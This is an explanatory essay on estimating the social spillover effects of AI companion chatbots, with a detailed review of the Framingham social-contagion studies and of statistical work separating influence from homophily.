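Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, describe a slower change across whole populations, which they call reduced human social influence. As chatbots make up more of people's relationships, more of the influence on each person comes from AI, including AI that only their friends talk to. Knox and colleagues worry that social norms could stop changing, that people would notice each other's suffering less, and that whoever controls the chatbots could manipulate many people at once. Users might become more alike if their chatbots all steer them towards common choices, or less alike if each chatbot reinforces its user's eccentricities.

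Knox and colleagues present these links as speculative and say the effects might appear only over long periods and at large scale. The effect on wellbeing is also unclear, because if people influence each other less, both good and bad moods and habits should spread less.

### Direct, spillover and total effects

These paths can operate at the same time and in opposite directions, so researchers need a way to add up their effects. In most trials, researchers assume that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else. Each person then has two potential outcomes: their wellbeing if they use a companion, and their wellbeing if they don't. Only one of the two happens, but random assignment lets researchers estimate the average difference.

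When one person's treatment does change another person's outcome, statisticians call it interference, and two potential outcomes are no longer enough. They write person i's wellbeing as Yᵢ(own use, others' use). If own use is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and others' use is the number of friends with a companion, then Yᵢ(0, 2) is Ana's wellbeing when she has no companion and two of her friends do. Three effects follow, each averaged over many people:

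- The direct effect is Yᵢ(1, g) − Yᵢ(0, g), the effect of a person's own use while the number of friends using companions stays fixed at g.
- The spillover effect is Yᵢ(0, g) − Yᵢ(0, 0) for a non-user and Yᵢ(1, g) − Yᵢ(1, 0) for a user. It is the effect of having g friends with companions instead of none.
- The total effect is the population's average wellbeing with a given pattern of use, minus its average if nobody used a companion at all.

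The spillover effect may differ between users and non-users. For example, someone who has her own chatbot may mind less when a friend drifts away.

The biostatisticians Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran set out similar definitions in 2008 for research on infectious diseases, where vaccinating one child also protects classmates. They use slightly different labels, calling the change in the population's average the "overall effect" and using "total effect" only for the difference in outcomes between a treated person in a treated community and an untreated person in an untreated one.

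The direct effect is most useful to someone deciding whether to use a companion, and the total effect is most useful to a government deciding whether to encourage or restrict companions. Knox and colleagues also compare the world as it is with one in which companies design companions more responsibly. Compared with that world, companions could be harmful even if their total effect were zero.

### A town of 1,000 people

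Suppose that 200 people in a town of 1,000 use AI companions, and that using one raises a person's own wellbeing by 0.10 SD. Everyone has five friends, and each friend who uses a companion lowers a person's wellbeing by 0.03 SD. These numbers are invented, and no study has estimated the effect of a friend's use. A fifth of the town uses companions, so if the users are scattered at random, both users and non-users have an average of one friend who uses a companion.

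Non-users therefore lose 0.03 SD. Users lose the same 0.03 SD but gain 0.10 SD from their own use, so they end up 0.07 SD better off. A researcher who compares the two groups finds a difference of 0.10 SD in the users' favour. That is the correct direct effect, but the town's average falls by 0.01 SD, because the users' gains add 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02 SD and the spillovers subtract 0.03 SD.

Each user lowers the town's total wellbeing. Ben, for example, gains 0.10 SD, but his five friends lose 0.03 SD each, or 0.15 SD in total. The town would break even only if the direct effect were 0.15 SD, however many people used companions. With 400 users instead of 200, the loss would double to 0.02 SD.

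The opposite error occurs if companions make their users better friends. The table shows the same town with harmful, absent and helpful spillovers.

| Effect of each friend's use | Change for users | Change for non-users | Users minus non-users | Change in town average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.03 SD | +0.07 | −0.03 | +0.10 | −0.01 |
| None | +0.10 | 0.00 | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| +0.03 SD | +0.13 | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.05 |

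Comparing users with non-users gives the same result in every row. In the last row, a researcher who assumed that only users were affected would expect the town's average to rise by 0.02 SD, less than half the true figure. The town's average could rise even if companions harmed their users. For example, if users lost 0.10 SD and each of their friends gained 0.03 SD, the average would rise by 0.01 SD, although users would look worse off than everyone else.

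If researchers randomly chose who in a town gets a companion, the people without one would still have friends with one, whose use could affect them. Researchers therefore also need to know how people fare where few or none of their friends use companions, for instance in another town.

In a real town, users would probably be friends with each other more often than by chance. Suppose users have an average of two friends with companions, which leaves non-users with an average of 0.75. Each user still affects five people, so the town's average still falls by 0.01 SD. But users are only 0.04 SD better off and non-users are about 0.02 SD worse off. The gap between them shrinks to about 0.06 SD, so simply comparing the two groups also understates the direct effect of using a companion.

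### Deciding what counts as exposure

The example assumed that only how many of Ana's friends use companions matters. In principle, her wellbeing could depend on exactly who in the town uses one. With 1,000 people, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns of use, too many for any study to estimate an outcome for each.

In a 2017 paper, the political scientists Peter Aronow and Cyrus Samii proposed a general way to deal with this. Researchers choose an exposure mapping, a rule that sorts all the patterns into a manageable number of categories. A simple rule for companions would have four: Ana and at least one friend use one, only Ana does, only one or more of her friends do, or none of them do. A rule that instead counted how many of her five friends use one would have 12 categories.

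The choice can change the answer. Suppose the first friend with a companion lowers Ana's wellbeing by 0.03 SD and any further ones have no effect, perhaps because one friend being busy on Thursdays is enough for her to make other plans. If users are scattered at random, 67% of the town has at least one friend with a companion, so the average spillover is −0.02 SD instead of −0.03 SD. This almost exactly cancels the users' gains, leaving the town's average wellbeing about the same.

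The right mapping depends on which path researchers are studying. For displacement, they might count the hours Ben used to spend with Ana and now spends with a chatbot. For quarrels, they need to know how much his chatbot flatters him, and for a model update, which product he uses. If researchers leave out contacts who matter, such as friends of friends, they will treat some affected people as unexposed, and the spillover will usually look smaller than it is.

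Even if researchers assign companions at random, people with more friends are more likely to be exposed to a user. When a fifth of people use companions, someone with one friend has a 20% chance of knowing a user, and someone with ten friends has an 89% chance. A plain comparison of exposed and unexposed people would therefore partly compare popular people with unpopular ones. To correct for this, Aronow and Samii use the random assignment and the map of friendships to calculate each person's chance of each kind of exposure, then give more weight to people whose exposure was unlikely. This can't help with people who have no friends, because they have no chance of being exposed.

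### Who gains and who loses

An average also doesn't show how the gains and losses are distributed. In a September 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan argue that companions could deepen social inequality. According to SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026), they expect people with strong families and friendships to use companions as a supplement, for example to rehearse a hard conversation. They think isolated people are more likely to use them as a substitute, and may lose social skills from lack of practice. Their paper organises existing evidence into a framework and doesn't report a new trial.

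This pattern has a precedent in research on internet use. According to SmarterArticles, Robert Kraut's team at Carnegie Mellon University found small increases in loneliness among new internet users in the 1990s, but these had mostly disappeared when the team returned to the same households. In a second, larger sample, internet use predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with plenty of support, and worse outcomes for introverts and people with little support.

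The evidence for companions is mixed. Very lonely people seem to be drawn to them. In a 2024 Stanford study of 1,006 student Replika users, 90% reported loneliness. But that doesn't show that companions harm lonely people more. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether sycophantic chatbots had larger effects on people with weaker social ties and found no sign that they did.

The total effect of one person's use can also depend on how many friends they have. If each friend loses 0.03 SD of wellbeing, a user with one friend lowers others' wellbeing by a total of 0.03 SD, and a user with ten friends lowers it by 0.30 SD. An isolated person's use could then be better for the town than a popular person's, even if both users gain the same amount. But the loss per friend is probably smaller for popular users, because the limited hours they can withdraw are spread across more friends. If popular people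 do use companions to become better company, their friends may gain.

The people with the most to lose may be non-users who have few friends. If one confidant turns to a chatbot instead, someone with two confidants loses half their support, while someone with ten loses a tenth. Surveys of companion users leave these non-users out, and a town-wide average can hide their losses. In a town of 1,000, if 20 lonely non-users each lost 0.5 SD of wellbeing and everyone else's stayed the same, the average would fall by 0.01 SD, just as it would if every resident lost 0.01 SD.

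## The claim that happiness and loneliness spread between friends

The best-known evidence that happiness and loneliness spread between friends comes from Framingham. Between 2007 and 2009 Nicholas Christakis, a physician and sociologist, and James Fowler, a political scientist, reported that obesity, smoking, happiness and loneliness all spread through networks of friends and relatives there. They showed convincingly that connected people resembled each other, but not that people had made their friends happy or lonely, because friends may be alike from the start or live through the same events.

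### A network from old contact sheets

The Framingham Heart Study began in 1948 as a study of heart disease. In 1971 it enrolled a second generation of 5,124 people, who were children of the first participants and the children's spouses. They came back every few years for an examination, and staff kept handwritten sheets listing people who could help find them, including relatives and a close friend. Christakis and Fowler later defended their work in *Social Contagion Theory* (2011), where they describe how they computerised these sheets and treated each name as a tie. They used addresses and workplaces to identify neighbours and coworkers.

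Many of the people named were in the heart study themselves, so the researchers knew how both people in a pair were feeling. They had good data on families, with 83% of spouses taking part. Their data on friendships were limited because the sheets asked for only one close friend. In the second generation, 45% ever had a friendship tie to someone else in the study, and the average was 0.7 friends each.

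Fowler and Christakis (2008), in *Dynamic spread of happiness in a large social network*, followed 4,739 people from 1983 to 2003. They counted people as happy only if, on at least five days in the past week, they had felt hopeful, felt happy, enjoyed life and felt as good as other people. About 60% qualified at each of the last two examinations. The average score on these four questions was nearly 11 out of 12, so many of the people counted as unhappy were fairly cheerful. The results were similar when the researchers used the whole 12-point scale instead of this cutoff.

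### The regression and its results

Fowler and Christakis then fitted a regression, an equation that predicts one quantity from several others. If Ana is the focal person and Ben is her contact, the equation is:

g(Ana now) = α + β₁ × (Ana before) + β₂ × (Ben now) + β₃ × (Ben before) + controls

"Now" is one examination and "before" is the previous one, several years earlier. The controls include Ana's age, sex and education. α is a constant, and each β is a weight that the researchers estimate from the data. For loneliness, the left side is the number of days per week they expect Ana to be lonely. For happiness, which is yes or no, the left side is the logarithm of the odds that she is happy.

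Fowler and Christakis interpret β₂ as Ben's effect on Ana. They estimate it by comparing people who were equally happy at the last examination and whose contacts were also equally happy then. β₂ is positive if, among these people, those whose contacts are happy now are more likely to be happy themselves.

By this measure, a friend who lived within a mile and became happy raised a person's chance of being happy by 25% (interval 1% to 57%), or from about 60% to 75%. The figure was 34% for next-door neighbours (interval 7% to 70%), 14% for siblings living within a mile and 8% for spouses living together. Friends and siblings who lived further away made no significant difference, nor did coworkers. Oddly, a neighbour mattered about four times as much as a spouse. Fowler and Christakis suggest that people take emotional cues more readily from their own sex, and all the couples in the study were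 opposite-sex.

*Alone in the Crowd* (Cacioppo, Fowler and Christakis, 2009) applied the same method to loneliness, which it measured with a single question about how often people had felt lonely in the past week. People reported 0.29 more lonely days for each extra lonely day reported by a friend living within a mile (interval 0.07 to 0.50). The figure was 0.21 for next-door neighbours and 0.10 for spouses living together, and siblings had no apparent effect. Thousands of people took part, but the estimate for nearby friends used only 472 observations.

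Lonely people also moved towards the edge of the network. By the next examination they had lost about 8% of their friends compared with people who were never lonely, and people with fewer friends tended to become lonelier later. Cacioppo and colleagues compare this to a sweater unravelling from its edge, because lonely people may pass their loneliness on to their remaining friends before losing touch with them. But the researchers counted friends from the contact sheets, which listed an average of 0.9 per person, so an 8% loss is less than a tenth of a friend.

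### Two defences against other explanations

Happy people may choose happy friends. This is an example of homophily, the tendency of people who are already alike to form ties. Fowler and Christakis tried to control for this by including Ben's earlier happiness in the equation. If Ana and Ben became friends because both were cheerful, his earlier score should account for that, and β₂ should then measure what happened when his happiness changed.

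Their defence against the objection that friends share an environment was more ingenious. Suppose Ana named Ben as her close friend, but he named someone else. She probably cares more about him than he does about her, so if moods spread, his should affect her more than hers affects him. If instead a factory closure made them both miserable, it shouldn't matter who named whom.

The happiness estimates followed this pattern. A nearby friend's happiness raised the focal person's chance of being happy by 63% if each had named the other (interval 12% to 148%), by 25% if only the focal person had named the friend, and by 12% if only the friend had named the focal person (interval −13% to 47%). In the obesity study, a friend becoming obese raised the focal person's chance of becoming obese by 171%, 57% and 13% in the same three cases.

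The distance between friends provided some further support, though the argument differed between outcomes. A friend's obesity mattered as much hundreds of miles away as next door, which Christakis and Fowler took as evidence against local causes such as a new fast-food restaurant. Happiness and loneliness seemed to spread only between people who lived close together, which local events could also explain. Christakis and Fowler reply that next-door neighbours resembled each other in mood while other people on the same block did not, but they accept that something shared by immediate neighbours could explain part of the result.

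### Acne, headaches and height

One way to test a method is to apply it where no effect should exist. In *Detecting implausible social network effects in acne, height, and headaches* (2008), the economists Ethan Cohen-Cole and Jason Fletcher used a similar regression on a national survey of American adolescents. Having a friend with acne seemed to raise a teenager's odds of acne by 62%, and having a friend with headaches seemed to raise the odds of headaches by 47%. Each extra inch of a friend's height was associated with about an extra fifth of an inch in the teenager's own height. After the researchers adjusted for the teenagers' environment, all three associations shrank and lost statistical significance.

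Christakis and Fowler reply that the acne and headache results were never significant at the usual threshold. They are right, since the confidence interval for acne ran from a 9% fall in the odds to a 189% rise, and the one for headaches also included the possibility of no effect. But the height result was clearly significant. They add that acne, headaches and height might really spread a little between friends. Teenagers may complain of headaches more readily if their friends do, or share acne treatments, and friends who smoke or eat badly together may both grow less. The survey also relied on teenagers to report their own height.

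They also argue that these effects were much smaller than the ones they had found for obesity. That is true for friends who had named each other, where one friend's obesity multiplied the odds of the other's by about 3.3. Where only the focal person had named the friend, the published coefficient implies a multiple of about 1.7, close to the 1.62 for acne. The test shows that this kind of regression can produce an estimate of that size for something that probably spreads very little, but it doesn't prove that the Framingham results are spurious.

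Cohen-Cole and Fletcher had already challenged the obesity study in *Is obesity contagious?* (2008). They reproduced the result with the adolescent survey, but found that it shrank once they allowed for the teenagers' surroundings. In *Estimating peer effects on health in social networks* (2008), Fowler and Christakis replied that their own estimates lay within the critics' confidence intervals in all five versions of the analysis, so the critics had not ruled those estimates out. When Fowler and Christakis analysed the survey themselves, allowing for weight trends in each school made no difference.

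### Who names whom

In that reply, Fowler and Christakis accused their critics of treating an uncertain estimate as zero. The mathematician Russell Lyons (2010), in *The Spread of Evidence-Poor Medicine via Flawed Social-Network Analysis*, showed that they had made the same mistake in their own argument about who names whom. In the obesity study, the estimate was 57% when only the focal person had named the friend (interval 6% to 123%) and 13% when only the friend had named the focal person (interval about −28% to 68%), so each estimate lies inside the other's interval.

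Two estimates can differ significantly even if their intervals overlap, so it is better to test the gap itself. Lyons reprints the coefficients and standard errors needed for this test. If we treat the two estimates as independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in four for obesity and about one time in two for happiness. For loneliness, the larger estimate was instead for friends who had named the focal person without being named back (0.35 extra lonely days against 0.29), but it was too imprecise to be significant. Cacioppo and colleagues nevertheless counted this as evidence that influence runs in one direction.

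Christakis and Fowler concede that most of the intervals overlap. They argue that the order of the estimates matters more than any single gap. Across many outcomes and more than one dataset, the estimates are largest for mutual friends, smaller for friends the focal person named, and smallest for friends who named the focal person. Chance would produce that order one time in six, and it appears in three of the four Framingham studies that Lyons examined, but those studies are not independent because they share many of the same friendships. The contrast between mutual friends and friends who only named the focal person is also stronger than Lyons allows. The same rough calculation gives odds of about 1 in 80 for obesity and 1 in 20 for happiness.

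Even a real difference wouldn't show influence, as Lyons demonstrates with a simple model in which nobody affects anyone. Suppose everyone names the person most like them. If Ana names Ben and Carl names Ana, then Ana is more like Ben than like Carl, and her happiness will resemble Ben's more than Carl's. If Ben also names Ana, the two are probably especially alike. The model produces the same order as the Framingham data. It also works for shared environment if people name whoever lives nearest, since close neighbours go through more of the same local events.

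In response to a related criticism, Christakis and Fowler say the test fails only under conditions they consider unlikely. One is that people named as friends differ systematically, in unmeasured ways, from the people who name them. But this seems plausible, because popular people could easily differ from others in health, money or temperament.

### Similarities that the equation misses

Including Ben's earlier happiness controls for only one kind of similarity. Suppose Ana and Ben became friends partly because they both drink heavily. Both are happy at one examination, and by the next, years of drinking have made both of them miserable. Their earlier happiness gives no hint of this, so the equation attributes Ana's decline to Ben's. Christakis and Fowler acknowledge that their model can't fully deal with unmeasured traits of this kind. (Later statistical work showed that this problem is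 general and not peculiar to Framingham.)

Lyons also noticed that, in the obesity estimates, the coefficients on the friend's present and earlier obesity were about equal in size and opposite in sign. If the earlier term measured homophily, this would mean that homophily made friends less alike, so subtracting it would increase the apparent influence. Christakis and Fowler offer a more natural reading, in which the two terms together measure the change in the friend's weight. This explains the opposite signs, but friends' weights could still change together because of something they share, such as drinking together.

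Simulations give the method some support. Fowler and Christakis reported that it stayed unbiased in simulated networks with anything from no homophily to complete homophily. Iwashyna and colleagues also built artificial networks with a known amount of influence, in *Can longitudinal generalized estimating equation models distinguish network influence and homophily?* According to Christakis and Fowler, the method detected influence reliably in these networks, even when people chose friends on a hidden trait related to the outcome. These results show that the bias can be small, but its size in Framingham depends on the real hidden traits and how they changed over time.

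Friendships that end cause a further problem, because the regression uses only pairs who were still friends at the second examination. If friends who grow apart in mood or weight are more likely to drop each other, the remaining pairs will look as though they influenced each other. Noel and Nyhan (2011), in *The “unfriending” problem*, simulated this and found that it significantly raised the estimates of influence. Christakis and Fowler answer that friendships in Framingham were too stable for this to cause much bias. But *Longitudinal analysis of large social networks* (O'Malley and Christakis, 2011) found that differences in weight and smoking affected which friendships ended in Framingham.

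Lyons's most technical objection is that the happiness equation contradicts itself. Suppose Ana names Ben as a friend and Ben names Carl. Ana's equation includes Ben's present happiness, so knowing how Ben feels helps predict how Ana feels. Association works both ways, so knowing how Ana feels must also help predict how Ben feels. Yet Ben's equation includes Carl's happiness and leaves out Ana's. Both equations can be right only if β₂ is zero, which would mean no influence.

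Christakis and Fowler also ran models that avoid this circularity by relating Ana's change to an earlier change in Ben. They say these models usually gave positive effects of similar size, though with less precision. They also cite work by the statisticians VanderWeele, Ogburn and Tchetgen Tchetgen on when flawed network analyses can still validly test whether contagion exists. Such a test would still not make an estimate of 25% trustworthy.

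The confidence intervals may also be too narrow. The method assumes many independent groups of observations, but people in one town's network are connected to each other. Ogburn (2022) explains that ignoring such connections makes results look more precise than they are. The lower bounds are 1% for nearby friends' happiness and 0.2% for spouses', so even slightly wider intervals would include zero.

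### What "three degrees" means

Christakis and Fowler's most famous claim is that influence reaches three degrees of separation, to a friend's friend's friend. Their evidence comes from a separate, simpler test. They kept the network fixed, randomly shuffled who was happy 1,000 times, and compared the real pattern with the shuffled ones. People were 15.3% more likely to be happy if someone directly connected to them was happy, 9.8% more likely at two steps and 5.6% at three. For loneliness, the figures were 52%, 25% and 15%, falling to 2% at four steps, where the confidence interval included zero.

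These figures measure clustering. If all you know about a stranger is that her friend's friend's friend is happy, you can guess her mood slightly better than chance. The figures do not show that cheering up one person makes people three steps away 5.6% more likely to be happy. Christakis and Fowler agree that this evidence concerns clustering, not influence, and say they meant "three degrees of influence" to be "evocative, not definitive".

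The slow decline with distance is also hard to explain by contagion alone. In an example from Christakis and Fowler, Joe can influence Mary only by way of John. If each step has a 20% chance of working, Joe's chance of reaching Mary is only 4%. If happiness passed along single chains like this, the 15.3% association at one step would shrink to 1% or 2% at two steps, but it is 9.8%. They suggest that some people may pass on a trait without showing it, and people may also be connected by several routes. A simpler explanation is that clusters of people share a background or a neighbourhood.

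Missing friendships also make the distances uncertain. Lyons notes that fewer than a quarter of the friends people named were in the study, so two people who appear three steps apart may see each other every week. Christakis and Fowler reply that they found clustering to three or more steps in networks with far fewer missing ties, including the adolescent survey, where pupils could name up to ten friends. They also cite simulations on the call records of 3.9 million mobile phone users, which showed that missing ties don't always make paths look longer than the actual paths of spread. The clustering is therefore probably not just a product of the contact sheets, but more complete data on friendships still can't show what causes it.

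### Which parts of the claim survive

The finding that happy people are connected to happy people, and lonely people to lonely people, has held up well, and none of the critics disputes that the pattern is in the data. Contagion is a plausible cause, but the Framingham data don't establish it, and the case is weaker for moods than for weight. Christakis and Fowler themselves quote an analysis by VanderWeele of how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain away their results. He judged the findings on obesity and quitting smoking "reasonably robust" and those on happiness and loneliness "somewhat less so".

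Studies that assign people's contacts at random provide better evidence for contagion. Fowler and Christakis cite one in which students who happened to get a mildly depressed room-mate became more depressed over three months. But a room-mate is hard to avoid, so the result may not apply to a friend across town.

The statistician Andrew Gelman has since withdrawn his description of the obesity study's claim as "debunked". In *Here's a useful response by Christakis to criticisms of the contagion-of-obesity claims* (2024), he explains that Christakis had sent him a long list of later research. The list included a field experiment with 24,702 villagers in Honduras, in which some maternal and child health practices spread to at least two degrees of separation. Gelman still thinks the original paper lacked the evidence for its conclusions. The later experiments make social influence in general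 more credible, but most of those listed concern behaviour, knowledge or cooperation. A villager can copy how her neighbour cares for a baby much more directly than she can copy her neighbour's happiness.

The estimated effect sizes are the weakest part of the claim. The coefficient for mutual friends implies that when one becomes happy, the other's chance of being happy rises from about 56% to 91%. By comparison, 79% of people who were happy at one examination were happy at the next, compared with 42% of those who weren't. It is hard to believe that one friend's happiness matters about as much as a person's own past happiness.

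If the Framingham loneliness estimate is causal, an AI companion that gives Ben one more lonely day a week will also give his friend Ana 0.29 more. But hidden similarities, shared events and dropped friendships would all tend to inflate that estimate, so the true effect is probably smaller and could be zero.

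## Why influence is hard to tell apart from similarity

Shalizi and Thomas (2010) argue in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that if friends are alike in ways nobody has measured, survey data can't separate influence from similarity without strong extra assumptions. This claim is more general than those of most critics of the Framingham studies, who found faults in one particular method.

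"Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies" opens with the question of whether Ian would jump off a bridge if his friend Joey did. Ian might jump because Joey inspired him, because they became friends through a shared taste for thrills, or because the bridge is collapsing under both of them. An onlooker would see the same two jumps in each case, but holding Joey back would keep Ian on the bridge only if Joey's example was the reason. Similarly, if Ana is lonely and her friend Ben uses a chatbot, persuading Ben to give it up would make Ana less lonely only if his use was affecting her.

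### How friendship links hidden traits

Suppose that Ana and Ben each have traits that a survey doesn't record, such as shyness. Shalizi and Thomas assume that these traits affect both whom people befriend and how they fare each year. They draw a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Applied to loneliness, it contains this route between the two friends:

Ben's loneliness last year ← Ben's hidden traits → friendship ← Ana's hidden traits → Ana's loneliness now

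Influence would be a separate arrow, straight from Ben's loneliness last year to Ana's loneliness now. Researchers want to know whether that arrow exists.

If Ben was lonely last year, he is more likely to be shy. If he is shy, his friend Ana is more likely to be shy too, and if she is shy, she is more likely to be lonely now. Ben's past loneliness therefore predicts Ana's present loneliness even if he has no effect on her.

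The link between Ben's shyness and Ana's depends on their being friends. If a researcher picked two pupils at random, one pupil's shyness would not help predict the other's. Among pairs of friends it would, because shy pupils tend to befriend each other. Statisticians call the friendship a collider because arrows from two causes meet there in a causal diagram. Selecting cases by a collider makes its causes look related, and every study that compares friends selects cases this way.

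In a hypothetical school, half the pupils are shy. Shy pupils have a 40% chance of being lonely in any year, and the others have a 10% chance. Apart from shyness, one year's loneliness has no bearing on the next. Four in five friendships are between pupils of the same type, and pupils don't influence each other. If Ben was lonely last year, there is an 80% chance that he is shy and a 68% chance that his friend Ana is, so her chance of being lonely now is 30%. If Ben wasn't lonely, her chance is 23%. A researcher could easily mistake this gap of 7 percentage points for contagion.

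A bigger survey wouldn't separate influence from similarity, because a school where friends influence each other and one where they don't can produce exactly the same data. Statisticians call such an effect unidentifiable. Shalizi and Thomas show that the effect remains unidentifiable even if every relationship in the graph is linear, or if researchers add a third friend.

### Controlling for the past

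The Framingham researchers controlled for people's earlier outcomes, hoping this would account for whatever had drawn them together. But Ana's loneliness last year is only a rough guide to her shyness. Controlling for it would remove the confounding only if it captured everything about her hidden traits that affects her loneliness now.

In the imaginary school, researchers could look only at pupils who weren't lonely last year. Those whose friend was lonely then have a 28% chance of being lonely now, compared with 20% for the rest, so the gap is still 8 points. Among pupils who were lonely last year, the gap narrows to 4 points. If researchers also control for the friend's loneliness the year before last, a gap of 2 to 7 points remains, depending on the group.

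Hill, Griffiths and House (2015) used this kind of control in *Spreading of healthy mood in adolescent social networks*, which followed about 2,200 American pupils for 6 to 12 months. In their model, pupils with at least five friends in a healthy mood were half as likely to become depressed as pupils with none, while depression did not spread. They argue that homophily can't explain this, because they compared pupils who had started in the same state. That would be right if mood were the only thing friends had in common. In the imaginary school, however, nobody influences anybody, yet the same comparison would suggest that a lonely friend raises a pupil's risk of becoming lonely from 20% to 28%.

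### Asymmetry without influence

Shalizi and Thomas also tested the argument, based on who names whom as a friend, that Christakis and Fowler had used against shared environment as an explanation. They simulated a network of 400 people, each with a hidden trait valued between 0 and 1. People with similar trait values were more likely to be friends, and people tended to name friends whose trait values were near the middle of the range.

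Each person's outcome started at a level that depended on the trait, then rose by 0.4 times the trait, plus a little random noise, at each of two time steps. Nobody's outcome affected anyone else's. The researchers then predicted people's final outcomes from their own previous outcome and from the two earlier outcomes of the people they named and the people who named them. They repeated the whole exercise 5,000 times.

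The average coefficient was 0.026 for people the focal person had named and 0.002 for people who had named the focal person. Mutual friends get the sum of the two, 0.028. Christakis and Fowler took this order, with mutual friends highest and people who had named the focal person lowest, as a sign of influence. The first coefficient was larger than the second in about 77% of the simulations, whereas an unbiased test would give about 50%.

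The simulation produces this result because the people named differ systematically from those who name them, and because the relationship between the trait and the outcome is nonlinear. The coefficients are small, and controlling for more past outcomes reduced the asymmetry, so the simulation doesn't show that hidden traits account for the whole Framingham pattern. But Shalizi and Thomas did not choose their settings to make the effect large, and nobody knows what the right settings for Framingham would be.

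### Reflections and shared surroundings

In 1993 the economist Charles Manski described a related difficulty, the reflection problem. Researchers often want to know whether a group's average behaviour affects its members, but the members' own behaviour makes up that average.

Suppose a pupil's loneliness score rises by one point for each hour of daily chatbot use, and by another point for each hour in the class's daily average. Chatbots may take up classmates' time, leaving the pupil with less company. Alternatively, each pupil's use may directly make only that pupil lonelier, but loneliness is contagious, and every extra point in the class average adds half a point to each member's score. If everyone uses a chatbot for an extra hour, the class average rises by two points, one from the pupils' own use and one from contagion. Both explanations fit the data perfectly. But if a counsellor made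 the loneliest pupils less lonely, their classmates would become less lonely too only if loneliness was contagious.

A shared environment can mislead researchers even when they know who changed first. Ogburn (2017), in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, gives the example of Cam and Sam, two students in a neighbourhood where fast-food restaurants replace the grocery and the gym. Cam gains weight quickly, while Sam takes the bus to a distant shop for months before switching to fast food. The restaurants affected both students at different speeds, which makes it look as if Cam influenced Sam.

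Very large samples don't remove this problem. *Transmission of Mental Disorders in Adolescent Peer Networks* (2024) analysed records of more than 700,000 people from 860 Finnish schools. Pupils whose classmates had a diagnosed mental disorder were more likely to receive a diagnosis later, especially in the first year of follow-up and when several classmates had one. The researchers adjusted for parents' mental disorders, family circumstances and the general level of illness in the area. Pupils choose their classmates less freely than their friends, which makes homophily a weaker explanation. But classmates share teachers, bullies and perhaps a school nurse who is quick to refer pupils to a doctor, so contagion is only one possible explanation.

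### Measuring the traits

The most direct solution is to measure the hidden traits. According to Shalizi and Thomas, it is enough to measure either all the traits that directly affect friendship or all those that directly affect the outcome. In the imaginary school, a perfect measure of Ana's shyness would let researchers separate influence from similarity.

*Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks* (Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan, 2009) shows how much of the apparent influence between friends can be explained by their measured traits. The study covered 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messenger during the five months after the company launched a mobile service called Yahoo! Go. The percentage of adopters among a user's contacts was five times as high for users who adopted the service as for those who didn't. Friends also tended to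 adopt within a couple of days of each other, which looks very much like contagion.

The researchers had 46 measures of each user, including age, location, phone use and how often the person read pages about sport, finance or the news. From these they calculated each person's chance of having a friend who had adopted. They then paired people who had such a friend with people who were equally likely to have one but didn't.

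In the first two-week comparison, people with at least one adopter friend were nine times as likely to adopt as randomly chosen users, but only about three times as likely as their matched partners. For people with four or more adopter friends, the random comparison gave an estimate seven times as large as the matched one. Aral and colleagues describe this as a 300% to 700% overestimate of influence, although an estimate three times as large is 200% too high.

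Homophily explained just over half of the adoptions among people with an adopter friend. The other 49.8% is an upper limit on influence, because friends may have been alike in ways the 46 measures missed. *Multidimensional diffusion processes in dynamic online networks* (Easley, Patacchini and Rojas, 2020) gives some reason to suspect this. The study used machine learning to infer people's preferences from their earlier adoptions in a different online network. Matching people on these inferred preferences reduced the apparent influence of friends significantly more than matching them on the earlier adoptions and other observed traits.

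### Bounds, sensitivity and an extra lag

When researchers can't measure the traits, they may still be able to work out how much of a pattern homophily could explain. Shalizi and Thomas suggested looking for bounds, which are limits on the true effect that hold whatever the hidden traits are. If the lower limit is above zero, similarity alone can't explain the result. Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2013) developed such a method in *Statistical Tests for Contagion in Observational Social Network Studies*, without assuming any particular shape for the relationships. The method allows for any hidden traits of individuals, but researchers would still have to rule out shared shocks, because an event that affects two friends at once is not a trait of either.

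Sensitivity analysis instead estimates how strong a hidden cause would have to be to produce the observed result. In the simplest case, the false gap equals the trait's effect on the outcome multiplied by the difference in how common the trait is in the two groups. In the imaginary school, shyness raises the chance of loneliness by 30 percentage points, and 68% of pupils with a lonely friend are shy, compared with 44% of the rest. The false gap is therefore 30 × 0.24, or about 7 percentage points. The method's usefulness depends on how well the researcher judges which strengths are plausible.

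VanderWeele used this approach to conclude that the Framingham results for happiness and loneliness were less robust than the main ones for obesity and smoking (VanderWeele and An, 2013, *Social Networks and Causal Inference*). The critics' results for acne and headaches were not robust at all. Their result for height was somewhat more robust, which suggests that a result can pass this check even when contagion seems unlikely (although the teenagers reported their own heights).

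Another approach repairs the Framingham regression without trying to remove homophily. *Why and When "Flawed" Social Network Analyses Still Yield Valid Tests* (VanderWeele, Ogburn and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2012) proposes using Ben's state from one period earlier, instead of his present state, to help predict Ana's present state. With this change, if there is no contagion, the equations no longer contradict each other and the usual standard errors are valid. Researchers can therefore test whether there is any contagion, although their estimate of its size may still be wrong.

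The test assumes that researchers have already dealt with homophily and shared environment, which VanderWeele and An accept is a very strong assumption. In the imaginary school, the test would detect contagion that isn't there, because shyness lasts and Ben's loneliness two years ago therefore predicts Ana's loneliness now just as well as his loneliness last year does. Shalizi (2012), in a published comment on the paper by VanderWeele, Ogburn and Tchetgen Tchetgen, welcomed it as a corrective to some of Lyons's more extreme statements but thought that it too "goes too far in some places".

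Researchers can also look for a tie that reflects the same similarity but carries no influence. Shalizi and Thomas cite a study by Felix Elwert and Christakis that compared the deaths of wives and ex-wives to test whether losing a wife shortens a man's life. A man presumably chose both women in much the same way, but his ex-wife's death should affect him less. If his own risk of death is more closely related to his wife's death than to his ex-wife's, the difference is probably due to influence. This inference assumes that both marriages reflect the same degree of similarity. The broader method is called a negative control, and *Regression-based Negative Control of Homophily* applies it to obesity in Framingham.

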